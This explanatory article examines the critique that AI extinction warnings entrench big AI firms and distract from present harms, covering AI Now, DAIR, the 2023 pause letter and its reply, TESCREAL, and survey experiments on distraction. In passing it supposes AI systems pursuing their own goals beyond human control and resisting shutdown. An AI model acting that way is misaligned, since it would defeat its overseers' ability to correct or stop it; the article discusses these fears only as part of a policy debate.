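# The Concentrated-Power Critique of AI Existential-Risk Discourse: AI Now and Allied Researchers

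## What the critique claims and who makes it

Proponents of the concentrated-power critique argue that warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) wiping out humanity, many of which come from the people building AI, strengthen the few companies that already control the technology. They say the warnings also divert attention and legal responsibility from harms AI causes now, such as discrimination by hiring software or the exploitation of the workers who label its data. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, has pressed the argument since 2023. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and various academics, unions and civil-rights groups have made versions of it.

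Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically curtails humanity's future. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026), people who worry about this mostly fear either that highly capable systems will start pursuing their own goals and nobody will be able to stop them, or that a malicious person will use AI to make something like a new virus. Existential-risk framing means presenting such an outcome as the main problem that AI policy must solve. The worry is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running them takes compute (processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres), which many developers rent from a cloud provider, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Some critics dislike even the word "frontier". The newsletter of Mystery AI Hype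 Theater 3000, a podcast by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, criticises it for evoking both Star Trek and the colonists who treated Indigenous land as empty.

### Four claims that often travel together

The critique contains at least four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The first claim is that power over AI is concentrated in a few firms, which control the inputs, products and public decisions on which AI depends. *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's 2025 report, lists the main players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that Microsoft backs OpenAI while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. The claim can be checked against shares of the chip and cloud markets, ownership ties, and the chances of a newcomer training a competitive model without an incumbent's machines. AI Now's market evidence is mostly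 of this kind. But none of it shows what effects extinction talk has, since the firms could own the same data centres even if nobody had ever written about extinction.

The authority claim is that existential-risk framing makes AI firms the accepted experts on both the danger and its remedy. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists the ways critics think this framing benefits the firms. They think it advertises the product, since anything that could end the world must be powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and suggests to regulators that only the people who built the technology can save them from it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, also says in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the scenarios help the labs to hire, and he calls them science fiction.

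Authority doesn't require market power. The physicists who built the atomic bomb got a hearing on arms control although they owned no part of the weapons industry. Authority doesn't require insincerity either. The most common reply to the critique is that extinction warnings are terrible marketing, because they invite hearings, pauses and slowdowns just when the labs need to grow and sell shares. The newsletter Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) argues this, and Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, relaying an analysis by MIT Technology Review, makes much the same point. This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are a sales trick, but a weaker one to the authority claim, which is about the warnings' effect, whatever their motive. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction over the next decade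 above 10%. Even if he is entirely sincere, legislators may still conclude that Anthropic is the company to ask.

Governments consult large firms in every industry, and finance ministries consulted banks on banking rules without any warnings about extinction. To show that the extinction framing gave AI firms their influence, the critics would need a comparison. They could test, for example, whether firms make up a larger share of those invited when the subject is extinction than when it is copyright, or whether politicians who accept the warnings defer more to the firms' own remedies than politicians who don't.

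The distraction claim, that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, is easier to test. Researchers can test it directly with survey experiments, or roughly by counting news coverage, grants and hearing time. The claim assumes that the total amount of attention and money is fixed. Bristow and colleagues record that people on the two sides disagree about this, and that some of those who work on catastrophic risk deny that their field gets the larger share. Alarm about extinction might also make people more worried about AI in general, including its present harms. And distraction could happen without improving any firm's standing. Bristow and colleagues note that media companies also profit from frightening stories, so a newspaper could run stories about killer robots in place of stories about wage theft without improving the AI industry's reputation.

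The last claim, about liability, is that existential-risk framing helps firms avoid legal responsibility for present harms. One version in the inventory by Bristow and colleagues is that firms can appear to ask for regulation while escaping rules on "lesser" technologies that don't threaten extinction. Bills and court files hold the evidence for or against this. They can show whether a statute imposes duties only on frontier models or only for disasters above some size, whether it displaces the ordinary claims an injured person could otherwise bring, and whether defendants or their lobbyists invoke catastrophe when arguing for lighter duties elsewhere. The liability claim could hold even if nobody were distracted, because a legislature that knew all about discriminatory software could still pass only a catastrophe bill if that was the bill the industry would tolerate. It is also possible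 for public attention to be distracted while firms remain liable. A court can award damages under product-liability law that predates computers even when newspapers cover only superintelligence (hypothetical AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work).

Both sides conflate these claims. Critics tend to lead with market shares because they are by far the easiest thing to document, but market shares don't show whether extinction talk produced or protects them. Defenders do something similar when they prove that a worried researcher is honest and conclude that the whole critique is wrong.

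### "The Steep Cost of Capture"

The critique draws mainly on an argument about who pays for research. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker argued that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came from data and compute held by a few large technology companies, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Whittaker had run a research group at Google and taught at New York University, and she now leads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. According to a later account by AI Now, researchers saw around 2012 that existing algorithms improved substantially with just more data and computation, and the companies with both resources moved quickly to hire the people who could use them.

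Shah (2025), in *The steep cost of capture*, a blog post that recasts the essay in terms of large language models, sets out what follows from that dependence. Shah argues that academics who want to do prestigious work need the companies' machines and data, so success in the field requires good relations with industry. Researchers therefore praise the technology and shun colleagues who doubt it. They still look impartial from outside, and their support helps the companies win government money, most of which flows back to them. Whittaker drew a parallel with the Cold War, when the US military shaped what American academics studied and worked to punish dissenters. She argued that technology firms therefore influence what the public knows and doesn't know about AI while selling AI to the public.

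Shah objects that OpenAI, the company most people associate with language models, was not an entrenched giant, and that Anthropic and Mistral also assembled the necessary talent and computing power. AI Now's answer is the list of backers given above, which is fair for OpenAI and Anthropic. In any case, Shah concedes that newcomers do nothing to reduce researchers' dependence on industry goodwill, which was the essay's central complaint.

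His other objection is stronger. He cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. If so, the field chose scale because it works. AI Now writes that it is "no coincidence" that the preference for bigger models suits the firms that own the hardware. The progress of large models since 2021 favours Shah on the science, but it doesn't weaken the claim about power, because owning the hardware matters more if scale works.

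The essay appeared in the last weeks of 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when others were raising similar concerns. On 1 December, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite. The idea of capture has since spread to other fields. *Capital and CHI* (2025), which cites Whittaker, applies it to research on human-computer interaction.

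This leads to the authority claim, since firms that influence who counts as an expert on AI can presumably also influence who counts as an expert on its dangers. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* discusses an interview Whittaker gave to Slate. In it, she tied the "doomer" narrative to the surveillance business that supplies the data, and contrasted the marginalised people AI already harms with the powerful people it might harm one day. The Cold War parallel makes the mechanism plausible, but it can't establish how strongly the mechanism operates in AI.

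### The critics

Whittaker and the scholar Kate Crawford founded AI Now in 2017. The philanthropic organisation Luminate committed $1.5 million that year, over 44 months, according to its page *The AI Now Institute*. AI Now says that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, invited its leaders to advise on AI in 2021, and that it has operated independently since mid-2022. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are its co-executive directors, and Whittaker is chief advisor. It takes no money from corporate donors and is funded by foundation grants, which it says do not dictate its findings. In June 2024, InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups, named its funders as Open Society, Ford, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network and Luminate. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, set up the last two, so AI Now is independent of the firms it studies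 but not entirely of technology fortunes.

The institute has published reports on the state of AI since its first year, and they have become more frank. Kak told the podcast Computer Says Maybe in 2025 that the 2023 report was the one that named concentrated tech power as the key challenge. West said this was because public discussion after ChatGPT treated OpenAI as the primary actor, and AI Now wanted to say that this kind of AI does not exist without the big technology companies behind it. Kak also said that the authors are "very clear about our politics", so the reports are best read as the work of informed advocates.

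Timnit Gebru founded DAIR after she left Google, where she had co-led the Ethical AI team until December 2020. SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021) reports that the company terminated her after managers asked her to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models, though Google maintained that she had resigned. For those who believe industry has captured research, her case is a very clear example, but it is only one. A year later to the day, DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) announced an institute for research rooted in affected communities and free of the large companies' influence. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and Open Society funded it, and The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021) put the initial budget at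 $3.7 million.

Bender, who teaches at the University of Washington, wrote the disputed paper with Gebru and others. She and Gebru also signed the best-known reply to the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Bender (2026) objects first to the term "artificial intelligence", arguing that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that scientists who use it in earnest draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

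Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, is a safety engineer whose field covers nuclear plants, energy grids and weapons. In an episode of Computer Says Kill's *The AI Safety Circus*, she argues that AI companies are narrowing the established meaning of "safety" and substituting benchmark scores for it. She says the AI industry's safety work falls short of what other dangerous industries already have to do.

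Unions and civil-rights groups join the critique mainly through coalitions. Before Senator Chuck Schumer's 2024 roadmap on AI regulation appeared, AI Now and other organisations prepared a "shadow report" against it because they correctly guessed it would be weak. In July 2025, AI Now announced a People's AI Action Plan to counter the Trump administration's plan. In October 2026, it held a People's AI Assembly in New York with the media organisation More Perfect Union. Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the former antitrust official Lina Khan appeared there, according to AI Now's *Press Archives*.

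### A neighbouring charge, and a disagreement about extinction

Libertarians and many start-up investors also say that extinction talk serves the big firms, because fear produces red tape that large companies can afford and small ones can't. This is a theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage. AI Now shares the suspicion but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. West says the claim that regulation harms innovation is false. A consistent libertarian might have welcomed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but Kak testified against it in Congress in May 2025.

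The two camps also disagree about remedies. Opponents of safety rules often recommend openly released models as the remedy for monopoly. David Gray Widder, Whittaker and West replied in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI; the law blog barnoldlaw (2025) reproduces their abstract in *AI Infrastructure*. The two charges also need different evidence. The libertarian charge depends on what compliance costs a small firm, while AI Now's case would stand even if compliance cost nothing.

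The critics do not share a position on extinction itself. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Lajoie, Sridhar and colleagues, takes the view that the risk is illusory, as its title suggests. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), presenting the extinction story as one that the industry itself imposed. That history is doubtful, because Bristow and colleagues trace the worry to problems of control that people described in the mid-twentieth century, decades before there was an AI industry.

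Khlaaf's position is narrower. According to AI Now's summary of her comments to WIRED in November 2026, she separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and points to established methods of risk assessment. This position treats the danger as unproven and leaves open what evidence would prove it. Others object to putting extinction first. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, says that it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence (AGI, a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work) as the sole focus. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* (2024) summarises an article in which the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the debate should turn to who controls the technology. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argues from the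 left that the damage is already visible, so there is no need to wait for a catastrophe.

The distraction claim varies with the critic's position on extinction risk. If extinction is impossible, all the time spent on it is wasted, and the only empirical question is how much time that was. If the risk is merely unproven, some of that time might be well spent finding out whether it is real. A critic who says only that extinction is the wrong priority has to weigh it against other problems, and that depends on values as well as probabilities. Bristow and colleagues find that people who worry about catastrophe tend to count everyone equally, including future generations, whereas the critics tend to give most weight to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The two groups could therefore agree on the probability of extinction and still want to spend money differently.

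## The March 2023 pause letter and the reply from AI ethics researchers

In mid-March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, the researchers who wrote the first paper cited in the letter's footnotes replied that the institute was worried about the wrong risks.

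### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, watermarks to identify synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research.

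The institute's main reason for a pause was that labs had entered an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. It then asked four questions, about propaganda, the loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and the loss of control of civilisation. Many people already worried about the first two. The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter, but the remedy shows that the institute most feared what the next model might do, since a halt to stronger models would leave the current ones on sale.

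More than 1,100 people had signed by that night, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before its embargo ended and pranksters added names. The genuine signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Kahn (2023) also named the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. The list also includes Daron Acemoglu, who had co-written *How AI Fails Us*, so at least one prominent critic of concentrated power saw no conflict between that worry and a pause.

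The institute's funding attracted as much suspicion as its arguments. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* first called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, then changed this to a major donor. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the philosopher Émile Torres says most of the money came from the cryptocurrency millionaire Vitalik Buterin. Torres adds that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, was an early investor in DeepMind. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down his competitors, and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The institute says its staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups.

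Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and a six-month halt at the level of GPT-4 would presumably have suited a newcomer. Still, the letter fits poorly with the simplest form of the authority claim, because the institute wanted to stop the companies that had the most authority to gain from talk of catastrophe.

### A citation that its authors rejected

The letter's first sentence states that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote lists twelve works in support. The first is the paper over which Gebru left Google. The paper's argument explains why its authors objected.

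Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, define a language model as a system that learns to predict which word or character is likely to come next in a text or fill a gap in it. They argue that language pairs forms with meanings but the training data contains only the forms, so a model has no access to meaning, however much text it processes. People find the output coherent because they are so used to inferring a speaker's intentions that they do it even when there is no speaker. Bender, Gebru and colleagues call such a system a stochastic parrot because it stitches together linguistic forms according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean.

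Their worries follow from this view of language models and from the models' size. Huge collections of web text overrepresent dominant and often bigoted views, and nobody can document them properly afterwards. Training uses a great deal of energy, and the people who suffer most from climate change rarely benefit from the models. Researchers spend years trying to beat tests of understanding with systems that, on this view, understand nothing. The models can also produce fluent text that nobody is accountable for. They give the example of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's translation system turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

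Gebru objected to the citation on Twitter two days after the letter came out. According to ForkLog, she wrote that one of the paper's main points was that claiming human-competitive intelligence for language models is itself among their biggest harms. Tegmark replied that citing someone means claiming only that they endorse that sentence. This doesn't help him, because the sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, which the paper denies language models have. At most, he could say that the paper supports the half of the sentence about risk. Gebru's summary also slightly overstates the paper's position, since hype is one of several concerns in it, and costs and biased data get more space.

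Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work is cited in the same footnote, had a different complaint. She had co-written a paper arguing that existing AI could affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. She told Reuters that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to make those risks worse. Someone who holds her view can take extinction seriously and still think the letter is wrong about where the danger comes from.

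### The reply of 31 March

Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the letter in a joint statement published by DAIR (2023). Mitchell had also worked on ethical AI at Google and had since moved to the AI company Hugging Face.

The four researchers began by agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including the one on provenance and watermarking, which they said they had proposed in 2021. They also shared ground with the institute on accountability, since the institute wanted liability for AI-caused harm and the researchers wanted builders to be responsible for what their products put out. Their claim that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" was therefore too harsh, at least about the policy list. It was more accurate about the pause itself, which would not have withdrawn any products.

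The researchers objected mainly to the phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language makes people believe a sentient being is behind the text, and so trust it too much. They also wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Describing a chatbot as a mind attributes agency to the chatbot, which draws attention to its bad behaviour and away from the company's decision to build and sell it.

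The first part of this claim is psychologically plausible. The second needs more support, because people often attribute agency to a thing and hold someone else responsible for it. A dog has agency, for example, but its owner can still be liable when it bites. To show that talk of digital minds lets anyone escape liability, one would need to find a court or legislature that had accepted this reasoning.

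They listed three ongoing harms: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few companies; a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the supply of reliable information; and the concentration of power in few hands, which worsens social inequality. The short statement gives no figures for any of these. Data workers in Kenya have since described the conditions behind the first. AI Now had raised the third, the concentrated-power claim, two days earlier. The AI Now Institute's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause* (2023) relays an interview in which Sarah Myers West worried that exaggerated claims about AI could distract from more pressing concerns. She said that without new policy, the few companies with the resources to build such tools would decide AI's direction.

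The four researchers wanted rules to ensure that people always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and to make organisations document and disclose their training data and model architectures. They said the companies that build and deploy tools should be responsible for making them safe. They also called for regulation to prevent exploitative labour practices but didn't say what it should require about pay, contracts or psychological care.

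The 2021 paper went further on data than the reply, which calls only for disclosure. In the paper, Bender and colleagues proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document within that budget. If a government had made this a legal requirement, it might have stopped the next model more effectively than the proposed moratorium, since nobody could document most of the web.

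The two sides came closest on who should make decisions about AI. The institute had written that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a position that critics of concentrated power share. The four researchers quoted this with approval, but added that the decisions shouldn't be left to academics enjoying an "AI summer" either, since most of them depend financially on Silicon Valley. Whittaker makes the same argument about capture. The researchers wanted the people most affected by AI systems to have a say, such as migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers.

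The institute's practical proposals were less democratic than its slogan, since they gave the job of writing the safety protocols to "AI labs and independent experts". The letter's footnotes also show that even people who wanted to take decisions away from the companies had to rely on them to say what the technology could do. As evidence that current systems were becoming human-competitive, the letter cites OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a document by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. For the acknowledgement of risk by "top AI labs", it cites interviews with the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind. This reliance supports the authority claim, though it may result less from existential-risk framing than from the companies' control over access to the models.

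The philosopher Mark Alfano put the suspicion more bluntly in a comment under the Daily Nous post. He wrote that the risk was that people would lose control to the ultra-wealthy, including some who had signed the letter, rather than to AI.

### Longtermism and "TESCREAL"

The four researchers traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its supporters reason that future people matter as much as living ones, that there may be vastly more of them, and that our actions affect whether they exist and how well they live.

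Torres cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people. On that figure, lowering the probability of extinction by one part in 10^40 would be worth 10^18 lives in expectation, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. No programme against poverty or discrimination could do as much good by this calculation. Someone who accepts it and neglects present harms has judged them small by comparison, rather than been distracted from them. The calculation therefore offers a motive for the neglect that the distraction claim describes, and it explains why the four researchers thought a short statement about chatbots had to mention moral philosophy.

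However, the case for a pause doesn't depend on the calculation. The institute wrote about "us" and "our civilization", not about trillions of descendants. Anyone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everybody within thirty years has a good reason to want a pause for the sake of people already born. Whether 5% is a sensible figure is a question about AI, not about longtermism.

Torres and Gebru later broadened their criticism to cover seven overlapping movements, for which Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance humans beyond their present form. Extropians and cosmists look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence to transform the world soon. Rationalists, a community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists try to use evidence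 to do as much good as possible, and longtermism grew out of their movement.

According to Torres, these movements share members and a vision of technological utopia, and superintelligence is the most direct route to it. In this account, the "doomers", who expect AI to kill us, and the "accelerationists", who want it faster, disagree about the risk but want much the same future. Torres places the Future of Life Institute between them. Torres also traces transhumanism back to eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In the academic version, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Gebru and Torres conclude that the old discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language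 of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. They urge researchers to work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

One objection is that an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also gave statistics the concept of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. Whether a highly capable system would resist being switched off likewise does not depend on who first thought of the problem. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, adds that the label groups together people who disagree, since many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. Brennan grants that the acronym helps bring out assumptions these people share, but argues that the real dispute is factual and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". On Brennan's account, people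 who expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years worry about AI, and those who do not expect this will worry more about climate change.

That last remark goes too far, because how much someone will give up to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk depends on whose interests they count. In the TESCREAL argument, Gebru and Torres also address why companies set out to build AGI, as well as whether the danger is real. Why companies did so is a historical question, and the beliefs of founders and early investors are the right sort of evidence for it, though Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google are after profit. Intellectual history can't establish the clause about evading accountability, which repeats the liability claim.

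### Answers from the letter's side

The Future of Life Institute answered common objections in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on the same day as the reply. Mitchell had complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute gave the fairly good answer that the total computation in a training run is a usable proxy, and that a pause could apply above a threshold. On hype, it said it assumed AGI was possible and would arrive sooner than many had expected, but admitted it might be wrong.

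The Future of Life Institute also denied being indifferent to present harms. It named discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the concentration of economic power, and said that it had supported the EU's AI Act and its proposed directive on liability for AI. "These are not mutually exclusive challenges," it wrote. Its support for liability rules counts against any suggestion that it wanted to shield companies from the courts. Its point about exclusivity is weaker, because one organisation can care about both kinds of harm while newspapers and legislators, who have less time, attend only to the more frightening one. Researchers have since used survey experiments to test whether this happens.

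The institute was also more charitable to the companies than its critics were. It believed that the labs' leaders wanted a pause but felt compelled by competition to carry on. If so, a public commitment by all of them would have let each one pause without falling behind the others, but none of the leading labs made such a commitment.

Signatories supported the pause for different reasons. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, repeated the disputed phrase about digital minds in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Bengio took a broader view in a blog post that April, writing that political manipulation and disinformation were easier to foresee than systems that turn harmful against their programmers' wishes, and that both needed study. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, didn't believe that they were close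 to general intelligence, but he signed because he thought that unreliable systems in wide use were dangerous enough. His signature is evidence against the view that support for the pause depended on believing the hype. He agreed with much of what Bender says about the technology but reached the opposite conclusion about the letter.

### One sentence in May

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had defended the March letter to Reuters, arguing that it is sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio also signed,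 as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had just left Google.

The critics had a better case against the new statement than against the March letter. The letter would have delayed these companies by six months, whereas the statement did not require them to stop training, disclose any data or accept liability for anything. The institute had at least mentioned propaganda, jobs and watermarks in March, but the only harm named in the new statement was extinction. The comparison with nuclear war also suggested that AI was a matter for governments and a small circle of experts, and three of the best-known experts who signed ran the companies. Altman had proposed licensing to the Senate two weeks earlier.

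In August, Bender (2023) contrasted "grounded science that investigates real harms" with "glorified press releases about existential risks" in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. "Press release" is a reasonably fair description of a one-sentence statement that chief executives signed and that committed them to nothing. It fits Hinton's and Bengio's support for the statement less well, since neither had a frontier model to sell.

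There is also an innocent explanation for the executives' behaviour. A chief executive who is really frightened, but who expects rivals to continue whatever he does, might well sign a warning and go on training. From outside, he would look the same as one who signs for the publicity. The two should respond differently to a binding rule that would restrain every company at once, because the frightened executive ought to welcome it. The statement contained no such rule, so signing it didn't show which motive an executive had. The executives' call in 2026 to slow down is a better opportunity to find out.

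### What later progress does to the reply

Systems built on language models now write working software, solve research-level mathematics problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. This makes it much harder to treat "human-competitive intelligence" as something that enthusiasts imagined, as the four researchers could in 2023. Bender and colleagues suspected in 2021 that models passed tests of understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the data. That was a fair suspicion about the tests of the time, but a model can't produce a proof that a checking program accepts by exploiting such cues.

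Their theoretical argument has lost some of its force as well, because it concerned systems that learn only by predicting text. Developers now also train models on images and reward them when their code passes its tests or their answers are correct, so the models no longer learn from form alone. Whether any of this amounts to understanding is still an open question, but much of the worry about dangerous systems doesn't depend on the answer. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Marcus Arvan compared chatbots to the ghosts in Pac-Man, which catch the player whether or not they really have the goal of doing so.

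The models' progress means that the reply's description of powerful digital minds as "imaginary" now looks wrong. Khlaaf's more modest claim, that extinction claims are unsubstantiated, is still defensible, because nothing in that progress shows that the models will kill everyone. Someone who shares her view can accept every benchmark result, but can no longer defend that view by arguing that the models are incapable.

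The premises about responsibility don't depend on what the models can do. A company that trains a system on undisclosed data and sells it is equally answerable for the results whether the system is brilliant or only mimics its training data. The company is also equally answerable for what it pays the people who label the data, and for whether migrants and artists have any say. Some of these points have probably become more pressing, since people will trust a better model more readily and the company that owns it has more power.

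The four researchers also insisted that the race to build larger models is "not a preordained path" but a series of decisions that companies make for profit. Progress since 2023 does not affect this point. The Future of Life Institute relies on it as much as its critics do, because asking companies to pause would be pointless if they had no choice about continuing.

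## Survey experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply, asks why we shouldn't care about both. The Future of Life Institute had given critics of its pause letter much the same answer. Whether concern about one kind of risk crowds out concern about the other is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whose concern it is.

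If the distraction claim is about individuals, it means that hearing warnings about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. If it is about the media and funders, it means that editors run fewer stories on, say, biased hiring software, or foundations give less to the people who study it, because the space or money goes to extinction risk instead. If it is about lawmakers, it means that the warnings lead them to hold fewer hearings on present harms, or pass fewer and weaker laws against them.

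All three versions of the distraction claim compare what happened with what would have happened without the warnings, so simple counts can't settle them. Extinction could fill a third of AI coverage without displacing any stories about discrimination if editors published more about AI overall, or it could fill a twentieth and still displace an important investigation.

### The Zurich experiments

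Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim as it applies to individuals. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by gender and ideology. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses in advance, which gave them less freedom to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

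Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how sensational they were.

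Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. On the capability question, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised after Study 1 that this question mixed likelihood with capability, so they added one question about how likely each outcome was within ten years and another about how significant its impact would be if it happened.

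Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely, even when they had just read about extinction. The extinction headlines did raise how capable they thought AI was of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The headlines had the following effects on ratings of immediate harms.

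| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so a few were likely to look significant by chance, and the adjusted P values correct for this.

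A negative number in the table would indicate distraction, but six of the seven estimates are positive. Only one estimate, from Study 1, is clearly significant, and it suggests that reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing present harms. The one negative estimate is for the rating of impact in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed significance.

The fall did not recur in Study 3, whose estimates deserve more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on impact, so any fall among Americans like these is probably no more than 0.2 points out of ten. However, only Study 2 had British participants, and Hoes and Gilardi followed it up only in the United States. The headlines may have had a different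 effect in Britain, so a repeat there would be more useful than another American study.

The impact question is also a strange measure. Participants rated existential risks about as high in impact as immediate ones. Taken literally, this means that a catastrophe for all humanity would matter about as much as misinformation or lost jobs, but participants may have been using the scale to express how seriously they took the subject.

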